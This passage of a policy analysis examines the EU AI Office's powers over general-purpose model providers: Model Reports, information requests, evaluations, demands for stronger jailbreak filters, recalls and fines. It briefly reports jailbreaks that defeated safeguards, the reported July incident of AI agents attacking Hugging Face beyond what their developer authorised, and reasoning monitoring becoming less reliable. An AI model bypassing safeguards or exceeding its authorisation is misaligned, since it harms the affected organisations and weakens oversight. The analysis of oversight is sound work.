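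A researcher known as Pliny the Liberator reported bypassing Fable 5's safeguards soon after launch. Anthropic replied that his examples didn't prove a real jailbreak, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026). FAR.AI's results for xAI and Google, both signatories, are stronger evidence that safeguards have been defeated.

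As of mid-October 2026, no company is publicly known to have reported to the AI Office under the Code that users had defeated its safeguards. Unpublished reports may exist, because the Office must treat what signatories send it as confidential.

The only publicly known serious incident report came from OpenAI and appears to concern the July attack by OpenAI's own agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. Lawyers and commentators disagree about whether such reports are compulsory. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required this one. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face incident reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

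The attack raises a different risk from misuse because no malicious user persuaded the agents to carry it out. The agents went beyond what their developer had authorised, which is closer to the Code's loss-of-control risk.

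## How far the AI Office can overrule a provider

Providers do not need the AI Office's permission to release a model in the EU. The Office can question the provider, test the model, ask for better safeguards and have the model recalled. But it normally reviews a decision the provider has already made, about a model that people are using.

### What the Office receives

The Office learns about a signatory's safeguards mainly from the Model Report, which is due by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the Office accepts a delay and gets an interim report first. The signatory may redact only what national security law requires. Under the Code, the interim report needs to include only the signatory's reasons for proceeding and any information about material changes in the risk landscape. The test results and the description of the safeguards can wait for the full report. For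 up to three weeks after a release, the Office may therefore have the signatory's argument that its safeguards are adequate but not the evidence for it.

Besides the company's justification and the conditions that would defeat it, the comparison with the fully elicited model and the limitations of each safeguard, the full report must include:

- all test results that help to explain the risks, including how testers scored them and what access they had;
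- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- the topics on which the company wants the model to refuse requests, and the system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model);
- new safeguards that the company plans for versions it expects to develop over the next six months.

Five samples reveal very little about a filter that rarely fails. If five of 1,000 jailbreak attempts succeeded, as they did for the invented Providers A and B, five random samples would have about a 2.5% chance of including at least one success. The Office would need about 450 samples to have a 95% chance. The Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples, and the company must also include any transcripts that materially help to explain a risk. A transcript of a successful jailbreak for a biological weapon would almost certainly qualify.

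The report must also cover developments that make safeguards harder to assess, such as a model's written reasoning becoming less legible to humans, which is one of the Code's examples. Martino Lena points to OpenAI's public report on GPT-6 Astra, in which OpenAI describes monitoring the model's reasoning as harder and less reliable than before. OpenAI released the model anyway and treated its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. The Office can question a provider specifically about a disclosure like this.

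Signatories keep further records that the Office sees only if it asks. Measure 10.1 requires them to keep, for at least ten years after release, detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, the products that use it, the tests and the safeguards. They must also track their key decisions on systemic risk and their reasons for choosing a particular best practice or state-of-the-art method. They needn't store this second group of records in one place and can compile it on request. The Office therefore has to know what to ask for, and a company that compiles its reasons afterwards may make them look neater than they were.

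### Questions and tests

The Act's powers formally belong to the Commission, which acts through the AI Office. The mildest is the power under *Article 91* of the Act to request the documents a provider has drawn up under the Act, and any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for a false or incomplete reply. The provider's lawyers may reply, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

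The fines for misleading information apply to replies to these requests. A signatory sends its Model Report under a voluntary code, so a misleading report may not lead to the same fine until the Office formally requests the report or the facts behind it. The Office can address this by formally requesting a document it already has.

If a provider's replies to an information request are insufficient for judging compliance, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board of member-state representatives. *Article 92* of the AI Act also allows the Office to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, without first sending an information request. The Office can appoint independent experts to do the testing. Before it requests access to the model, it can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about internal testing and safeguards.

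*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which contains the procedural rules, makes this power much stronger than the right to use a public product. The Commission can demand access to the model's parameters, its source code and the servers it runs on, and the ability to change the model's state during a test. It can ask for at least the access the provider's own employees have. The provider must remove restrictions that would materially impede the evaluation. This should allow the Commission to test a misuse safeguard by comparing the model with and without its filters, as the provider's own testers do.

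The Commission may also order the provider to turn off logging of the Commission's tests where the integrity or confidentiality of the evaluation requires it. A provider that could read the attempted jailbreaks might block those particular prompts without fixing the underlying weakness.

Experts must disclose their interests. When the Commission judges their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. This doesn't automatically exclude people who have worked for a developer, as experienced jailbreakers often have. The provider may object to an expert but can't veto one.

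### Demands for better safeguards

Article 93 contains the powers to change what a provider does. Its wording is narrower than many summaries suggest. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request that a provider:

- (a) take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- (b) implement mitigation measures, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level;
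- (c) restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

Articles 53 and 54 cover matters such as documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU. The duty to mitigate misuse risk is in Article 55, which Article 93(1)(a) doesn't mention. Read literally, that provision lets the Commission order a company to publish a summary of its training data, but not to comply with Article 55. To demand a better filter, the Commission has to evaluate the model and find a serious concern.

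Point (c) has no such condition, even though a recall is more drastic than a stronger filter. Measures under point (c) must still be "necessary and appropriate" and, like all EU measures, proportionate. A provider could argue that a recall can't be necessary when the Commission hasn't tested the model or considered whether a better filter would be enough. In practice, the Commission would probably need similar evidence to order a recall as to require a stronger filter.

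A provider that refuses a request can be fined, so the power is stronger than the word "request" suggests. A provider can avoid a formal request by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission may make these commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. For example, a company whose filter fails against a new jailbreak could commit to answering biology questions only from vetted users. If it later broke that commitment, the Commission could reopen any proceedings it had closed.

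The procedural rules let the Commission order interim measures before formal proceedings begin, including a ban on placing a model on the market. To do so, it must make an initial finding of infringement, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This is the only clear way for the Office to stop a release in advance. But the Model Report may not arrive until release day, in which case the Office would have to rely on the company's Framework, what it had learned in earlier contacts, or a whistleblower.

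A provider might also challenge the power to order interim measures. The Commission created this power in a regulation that implements the Act's provisions on evaluations and on proceedings for fines. Article 93 does not mention interim measures, so a court would have to decide whether they are a procedural detail or a new power that only lawmakers could grant.

### Alerts from the Scientific Panel

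Under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model should count as having systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts and the panel's reasons.

The panel can't order a provider to do anything. After an alert, the Commission may use its powers to assess the matter but doesn't have to, and it must inform the Board of any measures. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information on its behalf. Alerts give a scientist who finds a serious jailbreak a more direct way to prompt an official evaluation than a public post would.

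According to Verdict, a business technology site, the panel has 60 members. The Commission has separately named Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford, as Lead Scientific Adviser.

### Fines and the courts

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies when turnover exceeds €500 million. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists four grounds: breaching the Act, failing to answer an information request properly, ignoring a measure requested under Article 93, and refusing access for an evaluation. A provider can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently.

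Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to respond in writing. The provider can also see the evidence, although some confidential documents are open only to its outside lawyers and experts.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the breach or, if the breach continues, from when it ends. Each information request, request for access or invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the period, up to ten years in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which reproduces the rules. The period also pauses while a case is before the Court of Justice. If a company sold a model with an inadequate filter for six years, the Commission could still fine it 11 years after release, by which time its duty to keep the safeguard documents might have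 expired.

Providers can challenge fines in the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase them. On technically complex questions, judges usually leave the Commission some room for judgement but check that its facts are accurate and support its conclusions. A finding that the Commission's experts broke a filter in an hour and got usable instructions would be easier to defend than a finding that "1% is too high". It is less clear whether a provider could immediately challenge an Article 93 request, because the article doesn't call the request a decision, but the possible fine for refusing suggests that the request has legal effects a court should be able to review.

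### A safeguard that followed every step

A provider may use state-of-the-art tests, hire independent evaluators, report everything honestly and meet its own acceptance criteria, and the AI Office may still think its filter is too weak. How far the Office can then overrule the provider depends on which power it uses.

The AI Office can request better safeguards without showing that the company broke any rule. Point (b) of Article 93 depends on concern about a systemic risk, so the Office can ask a company to strengthen its filter even if the company followed every measure in the Code. The company's own limit doesn't bind the Office. Provider B, which tolerated a 1% attack success rate, couldn't block a request by showing that the rate for its filter was 0.5%.

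A fine for the weak filter itself is much harder to justify. The Commission would have to prove that the company breached Article 55 intentionally or through negligence. A company that tested well, allowed for error and relied on a Code that the Commission had judged adequate could argue that it took reasonable care. That argument would be weaker if the company had ignored a warning from its evaluators or set a limit no competent expert would defend.

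| What the Office finds | Can it request a better safeguard? | Can the Commission fine the provider? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The provider skipped important tests, but the filter seems to work | Probably not, since there is no serious concern about risk | Yes, if the failure was at least negligent |
| The provider followed every step, but the Office's experts easily get dangerous help | Yes | Difficult, unless the provider should have seen the weakness |
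| The provider followed every step, and the filter is mediocre but the remaining risk is modest | Probably not | Very difficult |
| The provider refuses a request for a better safeguard | It already has | Yes |

A provider has the most freedom in the third row. The Office may prefer a stronger filter, but a preference isn't a "serious and substantiated" concern. The Office could ask for the provider's reasoning and hope that this leads to an improvement.

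The provider has to justify in its Model Report why the risk is acceptable, but the Commission has to substantiate why there is serious concern when it demands changes. If neither can prove much because the risk is a rare attack that nobody has seen, the provider's decision stands.

### What signing changes

The Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act but not for breaching the Code itself. If a signatory fails to follow Measure 5.1, the Commission would treat that as evidence that the company hasn't met Article 55. The company could reply that it meets Article 55 another way, but it would have to explain why it abandoned the method it had chosen.

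Signing the Code gives the AI Office more information about a provider, because the signatory states its commitments and the weaknesses of its safeguards in its Framework and Model Reports. The Office starts with less information about a non-signatory such as Meta, so it has more reason to send formal requests.

The gentler first year for signatories is over, but signing could still help them if they are fined. The Act requires the Commission to take account of commitments a provider made in a code of practice when it sets a fine. A good record of keeping those commitments might therefore reduce the fine, but the Act doesn't specify by how much.

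Signatories can also use the Signatory Taskforce, which had met four times by July 2026, to find out how the Office interprets the Code before a dispute starts. The Act's enforcement articles give the Taskforce no role, so a company can't cite a lack of objections at a meeting as approval of its filter.

### The first requests

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks, sending requests for information to more than 30 companies. It almost certainly sent them on 24 August 2026, the date given in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer and partner at Prighter, which represents providers in the EU. Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The later date may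 come from a LinkedIn post about the requests that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, wrote that weekend.

Virkkunen said about ten companies received a set of questions on safety and security and about 20 received a set on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies were among the recipients. The Commission hasn't published a full list.

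The safety questions covered protection of the model, access for external evaluators and monitoring after release. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* adds that the Commission asked how companies prevent both people and AI systems from stealing a model, and what they did about the evaluators' safety recommendations. The second question is more revealing about misuse, because if a company had refused an evaluator's recommendation for a stronger filter, the Office would learn from the reply which safeguard to examine.

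None of the published accounts of the AI Office's first request mentions a question about how often jailbreaks succeed. The questions mostly concern what companies do, which fits the procedural reading of the Code. But a first request is weak evidence of how the Office will judge a filter, because the Office would need these facts under any reading.

According to Mätzler, the document was titled "Simple request for information". In other parts of the Act, "simple" can mean that a company may decline to answer, but Mondaq explains that this applies to requests about certain AI systems. Article 91 requires providers of general-purpose models to supply the information, so the title doesn't make a reply optional.

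The requests followed a summer in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as describing "close contact" with both companies, and notes that such requests come before any formal investigation. Virkkunen is blunter in cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. She acknowledges that companies' warnings about their own systems may be partly marketing, but says a company that calls its system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. The Code is more lenient and permits a release if safeguards make the risk acceptable.

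By 11 October, seven weeks after the AI Office sent the requests, the Commission was reviewing the replies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The requests alone are not proof that any company broke the law. As of early December 2026, no model evaluation, request for better safeguards or fine appears to have become public.

### Can the Office test these models?

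In mid-2026, 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Code's drafters had wanted 100 in the safety unit. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

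The Office's 40 safety staff work out to about four for each of the roughly ten companies in the safety group. A month of attacks on the scale of METR's template would take about 13 testers, a third of that staff. The Office also has to read Frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports, so it can't test every filter this thoroughly.

The EU has also depended on companies' goodwill. *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in July that the EU was relying on negotiated access to American models. Companies can stop granting voluntary access, as Britain found when Anthropic didn't give the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release.

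Virkkunen told critics that once the Commission's powers began in August, companies would have to answer requests and, where necessary, provide access to their models. The EU's cybersecurity agency supports the Commission's staff, independent experts can run tests, and the Commission has put out a tender for technical help with AI safety, including the evaluation of AI agents. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which summarises a report by the German news site Heise, adds that the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely only on what providers report.

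The legal case that the AI Office can overrule a provider is convincing, since a provider that refuses can now be fined. The case that it has the capacity to do so is weaker, because test environments still under construction don't help with models already on sale. Outside experts could make up for a shortage of staff if they are available at short notice, but no public case has yet tested this. The Commission has experience enforcing technology law against large companies, and fined Google €890 million in July under its competition rules for digital markets. But officials in a competition case can usually study conduct that has already happened, whereas to assess a filter they have to judge attacks that may come.

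A shortage of staff pushes the AI Office towards checking procedures, whatever the Code requires. The Office needs few people to notice that a company has defined no risk tiers for manipulation or has sent no Model Report. It needs far more to establish that a filter is weak even though it passed the provider's tests, and it must establish this before it can request a better filter.

### Information that only the provider has

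Having more testers would not resolve Martino Lena's objection that the Office depends on companies' own definitions. In one of her examples, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's abilities and counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the tasks it refused. This is cautious, since it risks overstating a dangerous ability rather than missing one. Another company could count refusals as failures and report a much less capable model.

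Providers have to explain their scoring in the Model Report, so the Office should be able to spot this difference. The Office can also run its own evaluation and choose how to score it, which answers Martino Lena's objection for the models it decides to evaluate. For the others, it still has to compare the providers' accounts.

Martino Lena mentions that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories. The rules already allow the Commission to demand the access that employees have, but only for an evaluation with a stated purpose and a deadline. A permanent team could watch a company choose its acceptance criteria and see a disappointing test result before anyone had written it up, but it might also grow too close to the people it was supposed to check. Anthropic has voluntarily committed to embedded third-party evaluators, but evaluators whom a company invites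 would not have the Commission's powers.

### Revising the Code

The Office could avoid some of these disputes if the Code were more specific, but none of the Code's ten commitments sets a date for a review. Under Article 56 of the Act, the Office is to encourage and facilitate the review of codes "as appropriate", especially as technical standards emerge, which leaves the timing open. The drafters suggested a two-year interval, which would mean a review in mid-2027.

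A revision could set a minimum attacker that misuse safeguards must withstand, or add the public taxonomy of safety decisions that Martino Lena wants in the next version. But the code is voluntary, and a demanding standard might lead some signatories to leave.

Guidance on the robustness of filters would be quicker, and there is a precedent. Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission sent guidance on external evaluations with the August requests. Guidance on filters could cover, for example, how long a safeguard against biological misuse should withstand skilled attackers.

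Individual cases could also raise the standard without any change to the Code's text. If several companies accepted binding commitments to keep testing their filters against new jailbreaks, providers might come to generally accept that practice as best, which would bring it within the Code's definition of "best practice". Other signatories would then find it harder to argue that doing less was appropriate.
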